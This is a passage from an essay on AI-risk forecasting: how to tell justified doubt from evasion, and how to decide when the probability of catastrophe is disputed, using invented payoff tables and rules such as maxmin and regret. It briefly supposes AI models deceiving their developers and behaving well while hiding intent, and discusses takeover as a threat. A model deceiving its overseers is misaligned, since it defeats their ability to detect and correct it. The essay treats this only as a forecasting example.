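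The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of nine. It won't show whether people can keep control of such a system, which is what someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% would most need to settle.

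## How can justified doubt be told from evasion?

The record of AI forecasts can't show whether people will keep control of systems more capable than themselves, so anyone judging that has to rely largely on arguments. Many people hear the argument for a high risk, find no mistake in it, and still don't believe it. Some of them are being sensible, but others are evading the question, which means they use doubt about the forecast to avoid forming or stating a belief about the risk while acting as if the risk were low. Both groups say that nobody can know, so it is hard to tell them apart by listening to them.

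### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different history of the ancient world when he was young. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other fringe historians. Each seemed to have practically proved his case, but one traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and chose to believe the professors of archaeology. He uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for refusing to be moved by an argument you know you can't judge.

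A law student commenting on the essay had a similar experience with the history of eugenics, where almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in 1927, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler. Few people today would say he was wrong, but because he gave no reasons, nobody can tell whether he had seen the flaw in the arguments or was just lucky.

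Bayes' rule shows why it can be reasonable to resist a persuasive argument. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true and then meets an impressive case for it. The probability of meeting so persuasive a case is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, because clever people defend false claims too. The person should therefore multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. That moves them from 1 to 19 up to 1.5 to 19, which raises the credence only to about 7%.

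| Chance of so persuasive a case if the claim is false | Multiplier | New credence, starting from 5% | New credence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 14% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 32% | 90% |

The top row describes Alexander and the fringe historians. False theories sounded as convincing to him as true ones, so he was right to keep the credence he had started with. By the same reasoning, someone who started at 50% should stay there. The calculation leaves any starting credence unchanged, so it doesn't make a low one more reasonable.

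In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Fantl explains when this defence is available by comparing arguments to coins. One head is hardly evidence that a coin is biased, because a fair coin often lands heads, but a thousand heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence. Likewise, if an argument relies on methods you have never learned, you could easily find it flawless even if it were misleading, so you learn little from failing to fault it. An expert who fails to fault it learns more, so Fantl thinks an amateur can sometimes keep a belief that an expert would have to give up.

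The defence weakens as the amateur learns. According to Fantl, a thorough presentation of a case also trains readers to evaluate it, and if they still can't find a flaw, the case becomes harder for them to dismiss. The calculation also covers only a case's persuasiveness. Any evidence in the case that readers can check for themselves, such as METR's measurements, counts separately.

Finding a flaw may also be weaker evidence than it seems, since people who want to keep their beliefs will find apparent flaws even in sound arguments. Suppose a skeptic would see a mistake in 90% of the bad arguments for AI risk and 75% of the good ones. Seeing a mistake should then multiply the odds that the argument is bad by only 1.2.

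Fantl mainly defends people who dismiss an argument whose conclusion they already know is false, such as atheists faced with a clever argument for God. A critic who says nobody can foresee the future of AI doesn't claim to know that there will be no takeover, so this defense doesn't apply to them.

### Is the case for AI risk too persuasive?

The 0.6 in the example is made up. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, has given several reasons to think that the case for high AI risk would sound convincing even if it were wrong.

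Sempere's most important reason is a selection effect in the arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years looking for arguments that AI is dangerous, but no community has put the same effort into the opposite case, because people who think the danger is nonsense usually do something else. Newcomers with objections therefore each meet someone with a polished answer and lose the debate, even though their objections together might have been stronger than the answers. Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian theology, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents. They also saw that the comparison can mislead, because defenders of evolution have well-prepared answers for creationists and are right.

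Sempere also distrusts the social pressure. He noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous. Taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, true and false, and he had seen some of this at a rationality camp for young people. One reply is that social pressure can also keep people from believing in the danger. Outside this community, AI takeover sounds like science fiction, and someone may need time and company to take it seriously.

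Sempere's third ground for doubt is that the argument is a long chain of reasoning about vague concepts. If a conclusion needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 33% chance. At 60% per step, the chance is 8%. He compares the case for AI risk to the case for a tax on land values, which seems airtight because nobody can produce less land to avoid the tax, though problems may arise in measuring what the land is worth without its buildings. Much of the early thinking about AI risk concerned imagined systems that didn't much resemble today's. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous but doubts that we can infer much from this about the next few decades.

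However, a catastrophe that could happen by several routes is more likely than any one of them. Five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of leading to disaster, give a 41% chance that at least one does. Sempere thinks, without being certain, that the risk looks more like a chain of steps that must all happen than a set of separate routes.

Cowen points to another possible bias when he remarks that prolonged argument makes people pessimistic. He is especially wary of a "nine-part argument" built on eight concepts from an old LessWrong discussion.

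All of this makes people more likely to meet a persuasive case for a false claim, so a persuasive case should move them less, though how much less is a matter of judgement. Sempere still put the probability of doom by 2070 at about 10%. He was rejecting estimates of 70 or 80%, and one of 96% from a man he met. Anyone who cites his reasons as grounds for ignoring AI risk is leaving out his own 10% estimate.

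The same reasoning can protect any comfortable belief. According to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, the first articles with solid evidence that smoking damages health appeared in 1950. A smoker who read them could have truthfully told himself that he knew no statistics, that doctors who study cancer tend to be people who worry about it, and that clever people make convincing cases for false claims. If he set the multiplier near 1, he could have gone on smoking with a clear conscience.

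Alexander admits that he trusts his own reason in most cases and reserves his helplessness for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad some people never develop it, because he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He could also dismiss such arguments more easily than someone judging AI forecasts can, because he could fall back on a consensus of archaeologists, whereas AI experts disagree enormously about the risk of extinction.

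### How people misuse doubt

LessWrong's *Fully general counterargument* defines the term as an argument that a person can use to discount any conclusion they don't like. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a 2007 post about what he calls a fully general counterargument, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time.

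If a critic can raise an objection against every forecast, they can raise it against true forecasts as easily as false ones. Being able to raise it therefore doesn't change the odds that this forecast is true (it has a multiplier of 1). "Experts are often wrong" may still be a good reason to be less confident in general, but that includes being less confident in the critic's own expectations. Yudkowsky describes a man who had learned that experts are overconfident and therefore preferred to assume that history would continue as before. The man then made a complicated and very doubtful extrapolation of his own.

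Intelligence and education may make this worse. Yudkowsky cites a study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people spend more effort attacking arguments they dislike than ones they like. Politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this bias, presumably because they knew more objections.

Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) describes a related misuse, in which someone applies a legitimate standard to one side only. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that the cow has changed since the rancher bought it, so it is no longer the same cow. But when he deposits his loot in a bank, he expects to get the same money back.

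In Alexander's other example, a government "Science Czar" judges research on the minimum wage. Economists find that it helps the economy, with a result that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The Czar asks for one in a hundred. When they meet that standard, he asks for a randomized trial. When they persuade governments to run one, he worries that other trials with less striking results went unpublished. Each demand is reasonable, but the Czar then declares the question settled when a team finds a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction at six restaurants in Ohio. A critic of AI forecasts does much the same if they demand a proven mechanism and a long record from anyone who predicts disaster, but accept "people have always adapted" based on a few anecdotes.

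Treating safety as the default lets someone reach a reassuring conclusion without evidence. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes this habit but doesn't reject all defaults. If nobody has tested whether a drug cures cancer, Alexander assumes that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. Someone who treats AI as safe until proven dangerous also needs a base rate to support that default, and has to defend the choice of reference class.

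Sometimes people produce doubt for a purpose. On 14 December 1953, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of almost all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking with public relations. A 1969 memo in the files of Brown & Williamson, one of these companies, said that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. The companies didn't need to prove cigarettes were safe, because people went on smoking and governments hesitated as long as the question seemed open.

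Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell this story in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*. Teagarden's (2018) summary, which has the same title, describes how the tobacco industry recruited Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences who knew almost nothing about the science of tobacco smoke. He and a few other physicists later attacked research on other environmental dangers. Oreskes and Conway stress that this group never did original research to support its opposition. They attribute its motives mainly to a fear that regulation would lead to socialism, so at least some of its members may have believed what they said.

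A critic's lack of original research is a weaker sign of bad faith than it seems. Herndon, Ash and Pollin mainly reanalysed other people's data on government debt, and they were right. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) looked for better signs by comparing the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, a pesticide manufacturer, and a think tank that played down global warming. Of the 28 tactics they found, all five groups had used five: attacking the design of studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language and influencing governments.

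Honest critics also attack the design of studies and look for reputable supporters. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that outsiders can't always determine intent. They compared five groups, all already notorious for manufacturing doubt, so their comparison can't show how often honest critics use the same tactics. Misrepresenting data or hiding unwelcome results is much better evidence of bad faith than either of these tactics, and four of the five groups hid unwelcome results.

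A cigarette company would have paid for doubt whether or not cigarettes were deadly, so the existence of that doubt was no evidence either way. But if a paid critic points out a real error, anyone can check it, whatever the critic's motive.

### Five tests

In most of these misuses, the doubter could have said the same thing whatever the facts were. Five questions can help show whether that is true of an objection.

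One way to test an objection is to check whether it would also have led people to dismiss warnings that came true. "The atmosphere is far too robust for people to damage it" would have counted against Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone, so a critic who says something similar about civilization and AI should explain what is different. This test can be too harsh, because even a good rule leads people to reject some true warnings. Anyone following Alexander's rule of trusting professors would have rejected Callendar. Suppose that 10 out of 110 warnings came true, and an objection applies to 95 of the false ones and only 2 of the true ones. A warning it applies to then has about a 2% chance of being true, compared with 9% for warnings in general, so the objection is useful despite its two mistakes. An objection that applies to all 110 leaves the chance at 9%. Nobody has made such a count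 for real warnings, so people run this test on a few famous cases and should put only limited trust in the result.

Someone who honestly doubts a catastrophe forecast applies the same objection to reassuring forecasts. If nobody can predict AI decades ahead, then nobody can predict that progress will stall or that people will stay in control. Applying the same standard doesn't always mean demanding equal evidence. A forecast that London will have no earthquake tomorrow needs less new evidence than a forecast that it will, because we have a long record of days without earthquakes there. This test is more useful for judging the critic's honesty than the objection itself, since a hypocrite can be right and a critic who is equally strict with everyone can still be mistaken.

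A doubter who wants to lower the probability, and not just widen the range, should have a reason to think forecasters err towards alarm. Simon had one when he pointed out that scarcity raises prices, and Sempere has one too. But such reasons are easy to find. People who worry about AI may choose to study its risks, while people who don't worry may choose to build it, so anyone can cite whichever selection effect suits them. Even a real bias justifies only a limited correction. If forecasters of AI doom typically triple the true risk, a forecast of 30% should become 10%.

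One test is whether the doubter can name evidence that would raise their credence. The Redwood Research post that gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance listed in advance the results that would raise that to about 15%. Sempere feared that he had made himself immune to arguments about AI, so he listed other things that could still change his mind, including successful predictions, his own experiments with new models, and the views of people he trusted for independent reasons. Writing such a list beforehand makes it harder to behave like the Science Czar. But a skeptic can pass this test by naming something useless, such as an AI seizing a country, so the evidence should be something that could appear before the catastrophe. Some dangers may give no such warning, in which case even an honest doubter will have little to list.

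A final test is whether the critic goes from doubting the forecast to advising people to do nothing. Not knowing how dangerous something is isn't a reason to carry on as before, though the tobacco industry wanted people to treat it as one. The test can wrongly identify someone as evasive when they oppose a policy for reasons unrelated to how likely the danger is. It can also miss a critic who never gives any advice but lives and votes as if the risk were zero.

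### Cowen and titotal

Cowen's argument that nobody can predict the results of radical technologies does badly on some of these tests and well on others. A reader who applied it to fossil fuels in 1938, when most of the emissions were still to come, would have dismissed Callendar. Cowen could answer that by then the fossil fuel era was well advanced and the physics partly known, but he would have to explain how to tell when a technology has become predictable enough.

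Cowen starts well on equal treatment. He describes nearly all reactions to AI, including the optimists', as "copes", meaning ways of coping with a frightening change. But he also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and sees no prospect of international cooperation to slow it down. These are forecasts about the medium term, which he had just said nobody is good at predicting. The word "cope" is also a problem because it can be applied to any view about AI, including his own.

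His remark about pessimism gives a reason why the error is towards alarm, but he names no evidence that would make him more worried. He wants a more convincing case from the worriers, yet he treats long arguments about AI doom as a cause of illusion, so it isn't clear what kind of case could convince him.

Cowen's advice to go ahead with AI also has grounds separate from his agnosticism, such as competition with China. In his discussion with Russ Roberts, he objected that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. Someone could share that objection while thinking AI very dangerous. So Cowen doesn't argue for inaction from ignorance alone. But his argument still requires the risk to be fairly small, and his agnosticism gives no reason to think it is.

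titotal's critique of the model behind *AI 2027* does better, mainly because it is specific. The complaint that a curve reaches infinity on the same date from almost any starting point wouldn't have touched the ozone warning, which rested on measured reaction rates. titotal also refused to endorse the curve on which progress levels off, along with all the others. At least one of the objections, the one about companies releasing models sooner, has a direction, because it implies that the forecast dates are too early.

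However, most of titotal's objections don't imply that the forecast is wrong in a particular direction. The six curves had dates, so later data could rule some of them out, but titotal didn't assign them probabilities and so never said how much any result should change a reader's view. Still, titotal easily passes the last test, having advised people to prepare for extreme uncertainty, which is hard to do but clearly different from carrying on as usual.

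### Forecasters who treat every doubt as denial

Forecasters can also evade objections by saying that doubters are in denial, lack imagination, or have a financial interest in the technology. These replies are as general as "nobody can know". Ehrlich could have used any of them in 1968 to defend his forecast of mass famine, which proved wrong.

If a forecaster treats every criticism of a study's design as a sign of bad faith, critics can't help correct mistakes. Calling a critic a merchant of doubt is particularly tempting because the tobacco story is true and shocking. Yudkowsky met a similar response after telling a man that clever people are good at defending false beliefs. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being a clever arguer without pointing to any flaw in what he had said.

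Equal treatment would require forecasters to examine alarming graphs as closely as reassuring ones, and to stop demanding rival forecasts only from people who think the risk is low. They should also have a reason for thinking that critics err towards complacency. One reason is that most people have underestimated recent AI progress, but this is much weaker evidence about whether capable AI would take over.

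The hardest test for forecasters is to name evidence that would lower their credence. Suppose that a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that next year's models will be caught deceiving their developers, and that this would raise her credence to 30%. Then if nobody catches them, her credence must fall to 5%, because the average of the two results has to equal what she believes now:

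0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

A forecaster breaks this rule by being alarmed when a model misbehaves and equally alarmed when it behaves well because it might be hiding something. If a deceptive model would also behave well, good behaviour may be only weak evidence of safety, and the forecaster's credence in catastrophe should then fall only slightly. But then misbehaviour must either be improbable or raise the credence only a little. This test can mislead in the same way as its counterpart for skeptics. If a dangerous system would show no signs until it was too late, an honest forecaster might be able to name little that would lower their credence except the passing of time.

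Forecasters also mistake doubt about a remedy for doubt about the danger. Someone who accepts Christiano's 10% forecast for the next twelve months can still doubt that the pause he proposes would reduce the risk, and a forecaster would be wrong to call that doubt denial.

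## What should one do about a risk whose probability is in dispute?

A skeptic who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.1% and a forecaster who puts it at 20% may never persuade each other. Governments, companies and citizens still have to decide what to do, even if they decide to change nothing. They can often decide without settling the argument, because a lower estimate changes a decision only if it falls below the threshold for a given action.

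Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost $100 billion. On average it pays if the chance of the disaster is above 1%, since

threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose a precaution that always works is worth buying when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. Someone should still buy it if criticism of a forecast halves their credence from 10% to 5%, but not if it halves their credence from 1.5% to 0.75%. A precaution that works only half the time prevents half the loss on average, so its threshold is 2%.

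Different precautions become worthwhile at different probabilities of catastrophe. Someone who lowers their estimate from 10% to 5% might still support safety tests that are worthwhile at 1%, but stop supporting a year-long halt that is worthwhile only above 8%. When the decision is how much to spend, rather than whether to spend at all, almost any change in the estimate can change the amount.

Before arguing about a probability, it helps to ask which decision depends on it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Both should take a precaution that is worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.1%, and neither should take one that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 10%. They would disagree about one with a threshold of 1%. Someone whose estimate is a range of probabilities has the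 same difficulty when the threshold falls inside that range, and needs some rule for choosing.

### Three rules for one table

The figures below are invented and use arbitrary units of loss. "Prepare" means taking cheap measures that limit the damage, and "halt" means stopping development for some years. The last two columns give each option's expected loss, which is the average of its two possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

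| Option | Loss if AI proves dangerous | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss for the skeptic (0.1%) | Expected loss for the forecaster (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| Prepare | 410 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Halt | 110 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The skeptic should carry on and the forecaster should halt. A government that doesn't know which of them to believe could use any of three rules, and the next table gives the results. Each rule favors the option with the lowest figure in its column.

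| Option | Average, 5% weight on the forecaster | Average, equal weights | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 11 | 100 | 200 | 130 |
| Prepare | 14 | 50 | 90 | 20 |
| Halt | 61 | 65 | 70 | 59 |

The first rule is to average the models, weighting each by how far one trusts it. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the weights. In this example, the government should carry on if it gives the forecaster less than about 8% of the weight, halt if it gives more than about 71%, and prepare if the weight is in between. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the models share. If every available model had left out the lithium at Castle Bravo, their average would have been too low.

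The second rule is to judge each option by its expected result under the least favorable probability one takes seriously, and choose the option whose result is best. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Most of their conditions are the usual ones for rational choice, but they add an aversion to uncertainty. In Daniel Ellsberg's example of this aversion, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people don't mind which color they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because red and black in the second urn would both have to be less likely than one half. The preference makes sense if people think the share of red could be anywhere from, say, 30% to 70%, and judge each bet by the worst figure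 in that range.

In the table, the worst case for every option is the forecaster's 20%, so the rule favors a halt. The main objection to the rule is that it would favor a halt even if ninety-nine models agreed with the skeptic and only one with the forecaster. The recommendation therefore depends on which models are considered credible enough to count.

The rule is also awkward for critics who say that nobody knows the probability, because their criticism can make a reader more cautious. In the earlier worked example, criticism of the forecaster's argument widened the reader's range from 24–32% to 13–36%, so a reader who goes by the worst case should now plan for 36% instead of 32%.

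*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a stricter one, which ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. Nobody could reasonably object to such a ranking, but the stricter rule does not rank any of the three options in this table above another, because each beats each of the others under one of the two probabilities.

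The third approach, robust decision making, comes from the policy researcher Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning for a best-estimate future. Analysts test each proposed plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it. *Robust decision-making* (2025), a university lecture on the method, contrasts this "agree-on-decisions" approach with the usual practice of predicting before acting.

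A common measure of failure is regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. If the forecaster is right, a government that carried on loses 200 when it could have lost 70, a regret of 130. Preparing is nobody's first choice, but its regret is only 9 if the skeptic is right and 20 if the forecaster is. The analysts would also report that preparing is the best option if the risk is between about 1.7% and 14%, but does badly above that. They might then improve the plan by naming warning signs that would trigger a halt.

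Analysts still have to decide which futures to test. If they include far-fetched ones, a plan may look fragile because it fails in a case that will almost certainly never happen, but leaving those futures out means judging them too unlikely to matter. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is better decisions rather than better predictions. The method does greatly reduce how much prediction a decision needs, but doesn't eliminate it.

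### Can doubt raise the expected cost?

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, other things being equal, the vaguer a tiny probability of enormous disaster is, the more it should count. People often do the opposite, dismissing such risks because the estimates are too speculative.

His reasoning starts with uncertainty about how spread out the possibilities are. Suppose the warming expected from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air follows a bell curve centered on 3°C, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1°C. The chance of more than 8°C is then about one in 3.5 million. Now suppose scientists aren't sure of the spread, and the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5°C or 1.5°C. The average standard deviation is still 1°C, but the chance of more than 8°C is now about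 one in 4,700, some 750 times as high. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fatter tail.

The doubt also makes very small warming more likely, but this doesn't offset the added risk, since extreme warming would do far more harm than avoiding warming altogether would do good. More research helps less than one might hope, because extreme events are too rare to provide many observations.

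Weitzman estimated a 5% chance that doubled carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He averaged the upper limits from 22 published studies and allowed for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils. He called the figures "unbelievably crude" and said his argument didn't depend on them.

He then proved what he called the dismal theorem. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people, and in his model its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is fat enough, this value rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls, so the amount that people today should give up to secure one more unit of future consumption is infinite.

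Weitzman knew that nobody would pay an infinite amount, so he set a floor on consumption, based on how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If civilization is worth ten times more than that per person, the floor is about 0.1%. The floor makes the amount people would pay finite, but that amount can depend heavily on where the floor is, and nobody knows how to value a civilization.

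Nordhaus, one of the critics of *The Limits to Growth*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, states the condition in a simplified model as

risk aversion > 1 + k

Here k describes how quickly extreme poverty becomes less likely, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Risk aversion describes how quickly the value of an extra dollar rises as people get poorer.

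If k = 3, consumption is 16 times less likely to fall to between a quarter and an eighth of its present level than to between a half and a quarter, and each further halving divides the chance by 16 again. If risk aversion is 2, the figure Weitzman used, each halving makes an extra dollar only four times as valuable, so the worst cases add less and less to the total, which stays finite. If risk aversion is 4, each halving makes the dollar 16 times as valuable and adds as much to the total as the one before, so the total has no limit.

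To estimate k, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, mostly because of wars and commodity prices. His estimates of k ranged from 2.3 to 4.5, so a risk aversion of 2 would not be enough. This is useful evidence about national disasters, but a ruined country can usually still trade with its neighbors and receive aid from them. A catastrophe that hit every country at once might have a fatter tail, and the record contains no such case.

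Nordhaus also found a mistake in Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from several studies instead of calculating one from their combined evidence. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging gives them equal weight, and in Nordhaus's example the result was about 18 times too high. He also argued from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice core data that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had expected this kind of objection and answered that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

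The theorem contains no policies, and for decisions this is the most important reply to it. Suppose an asteroid could destroy everything and no available measure could stop it. The expected loss might be enormous, but it would be the same whatever people did, so it shouldn't affect their choice. Nordhaus suggests testing how much extreme events matter to a decision by including rarer and rarer ones. Planners who consider only once-in-a-century earthquakes might ban building within 100 meters of a fault. If including once-in-a-thousand-year earthquakes hardly changes that distance, they don't need to consider rarer ones. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 meters, the decision depends heavily on the extremes.

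Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the theorem holds, but he recommended watching for one and mentioned "robotic enslavement" as a possibility. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. I think he was right to retreat to that position.

Only part of the argument carries over to AI. If a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, uncertainty about its probability doesn't by itself change the expected loss. Someone who thinks the chance of a takeover is equally likely to be 1% or 9% has the same expected loss as someone who is sure it is 5%. Doubt raises the expected loss if nobody knows how bad the outcome could be, or if it raises the average probability, as it did for particle colliders. It needn't raise the average for AI takeover, where the forecasts start much higher.

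### Do robust plans exist?

titotal criticized the model behind *AI 2027* in detail, then advised readers to find plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that could "blow up in your face". A blogger who works on AI governance praised the critique but rejected the advice.

The blogger first objected that the advice was aimed at the wrong people. A few readers of *AI 2027* had changed their savings or careers, while most people were doing almost nothing about AI. If the uncertainty is extreme, most people have a fair chance of seeing transformative AI in their lifetimes, and doing nothing is not the most robust response. Inaction is also a bet, because someone who refuses to act on a bad model still acts on another, such as the assumption that staying in one's present job is usually best.

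The second complaint was that robust plans may not exist. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in thirty years would do better to build up expertise first. A compromise between the two plans could work poorly whichever forecast is right.

| Plan | If advanced AI comes soon | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 2 |
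| Build expertise | 1 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 |

Under the averaging rule, a person should act now if the chance of early AI is above 47% and build expertise if it is lower, and the compromise is never best. But the compromise is best under both the worst-case rule and the regret rule, so titotal and the blogger could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what to do.

The blogger's argument is weaker for groups than for individuals. One person who acts now and another who builds expertise together achieve 11 if AI comes soon and 12 if it comes late, while two people who both compromise achieve only 8. A movement or a government can therefore often do well in either case by giving different people different jobs, even when no individual can hedge well.

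A similar argument took place in the comments under titotal's post. Ben West asked which less shoddy models he should base his life decisions on, if not the one behind *AI 2027*. Gregory Lewis answered that nobody has settled how to decide under severe uncertainty. He added that even someone who wants to use models should use a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight.

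Lewis's answer seems right to me, and it doesn't require titotal to supply a replacement model. Suppose the *AI 2027* model gives a 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 and the other models average 5%. If the first model gets a weight of 5%, the combined probability is 6.75%, less than two percentage points above the other models' average. Whether 6.75% justifies a change of career depends on how high a probability that decision requires. The low weight is a reason not to panic, but it doesn't make inaction the default.

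Another commenter, Arepo, worried about what governments might do with such a forecast. Arepo thought that redirecting much of the world economy towards early AI would need more justification than taking it seriously as a possibility. Arepo also feared that people would use the forecast to justify worse relations between the United States and China, and considered a war between great powers more probable in the next decade than an AI takeover.

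### When precautions do harm

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is quite modest, since the measures still have to be worth their cost. A stronger version forbids an activity until somebody proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong version gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. In the case of AI, nobody can prove that either halting or continuing development is safe.

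Suppose a pause in AI development would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 3% but make an equally terrible war one percentage point more likely. The pause would still be worth having, other costs aside. If it made the war three points more likely, it would do more harm than good. A critic who thinks AI forecasts are worthless can't be very sure how much a pause would raise the chance of war either, because that is also a forecast about AI and world politics.

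In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against drastic precautions. They think a measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harms nobody has yet observed, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

One of their examples is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations relaxed the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the restrictions had lasted, the public would have missed out on these benefits without knowing it.

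Their other comparison is with nuclear weapons. Controlling them has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and it has worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no ingredient that is comparably hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the leading ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to license models and restrict the publication of research, and they might want still wider powers for the next technology.

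This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy to prevent misuse, but it is less convincing against a pause meant to prevent a takeover. If the leading companies' most advanced systems are the main danger, a few months could be valuable, and Christiano is asking for only six to twelve. Still, the argument shows that a pause by the leaders alone would give their competitors time to catch up.

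Acting early on a disputed forecast has sometimes been right and sometimes done harm. Governments were right to restrict CFCs early, but officials in India treated an uncertain forecast as an emergency and forcibly sterilized people.

### Reversible steps and better information

People can limit the harm from a mistaken precaution by choosing measures they can undo. A company that keeps a model private for six months can still release it later, but it can't recall the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) once it has published them. When two options look about equally good, this is a reason to prefer the one that leaves more choices open.

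However, a temporary restriction may be hard to reverse if it creates an agency with an interest in keeping it, which is why an expiry date helps. Delay can also be irreversible. If other developers use the time to overtake a more careful company, that company may never regain its influence over how they build AI.

Waiting is most useful when people will learn something from it. Suppose a government with the payoffs in the first table gives AI a 10% chance of being dangerous. Its best option by expected loss is to prepare, which costs it 50 on average. Now suppose a test could show for certain whether AI is dangerous while there is still time to stop. The government would halt if the answer were yes, losing 110, and carry on if it were no, losing nothing. Its expected loss would fall to

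0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 0 = 11

So the test is worth up to 39 units. Even an unreliable test can be useful. If it detects 80% of dangerous systems and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones, the government should halt after an alarm and prepare if there is none. The government's expected loss is then about 30 units, so the test is worth up to 20 units.

A test is useless for making a decision if no possible result would change that decision. The result also has to arrive in time. Both calculations assume that a halt would still work after the test, which forecasters who expect sudden danger dispute. A skeptic who wants to wait for better evidence should therefore say what evidence is likely to arrive and why people could still act on it.

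### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced STABL, a research organization that will study how societies can adapt to advanced AI. They chart responses to AI on two axes, how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle score high on the first axis and low on the second. Kapoor and colleagues place many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics. Defenders of existing institutions score low on the first axis and high on the second. Few people take both seriously, and they make up the missing quadrant of the title.

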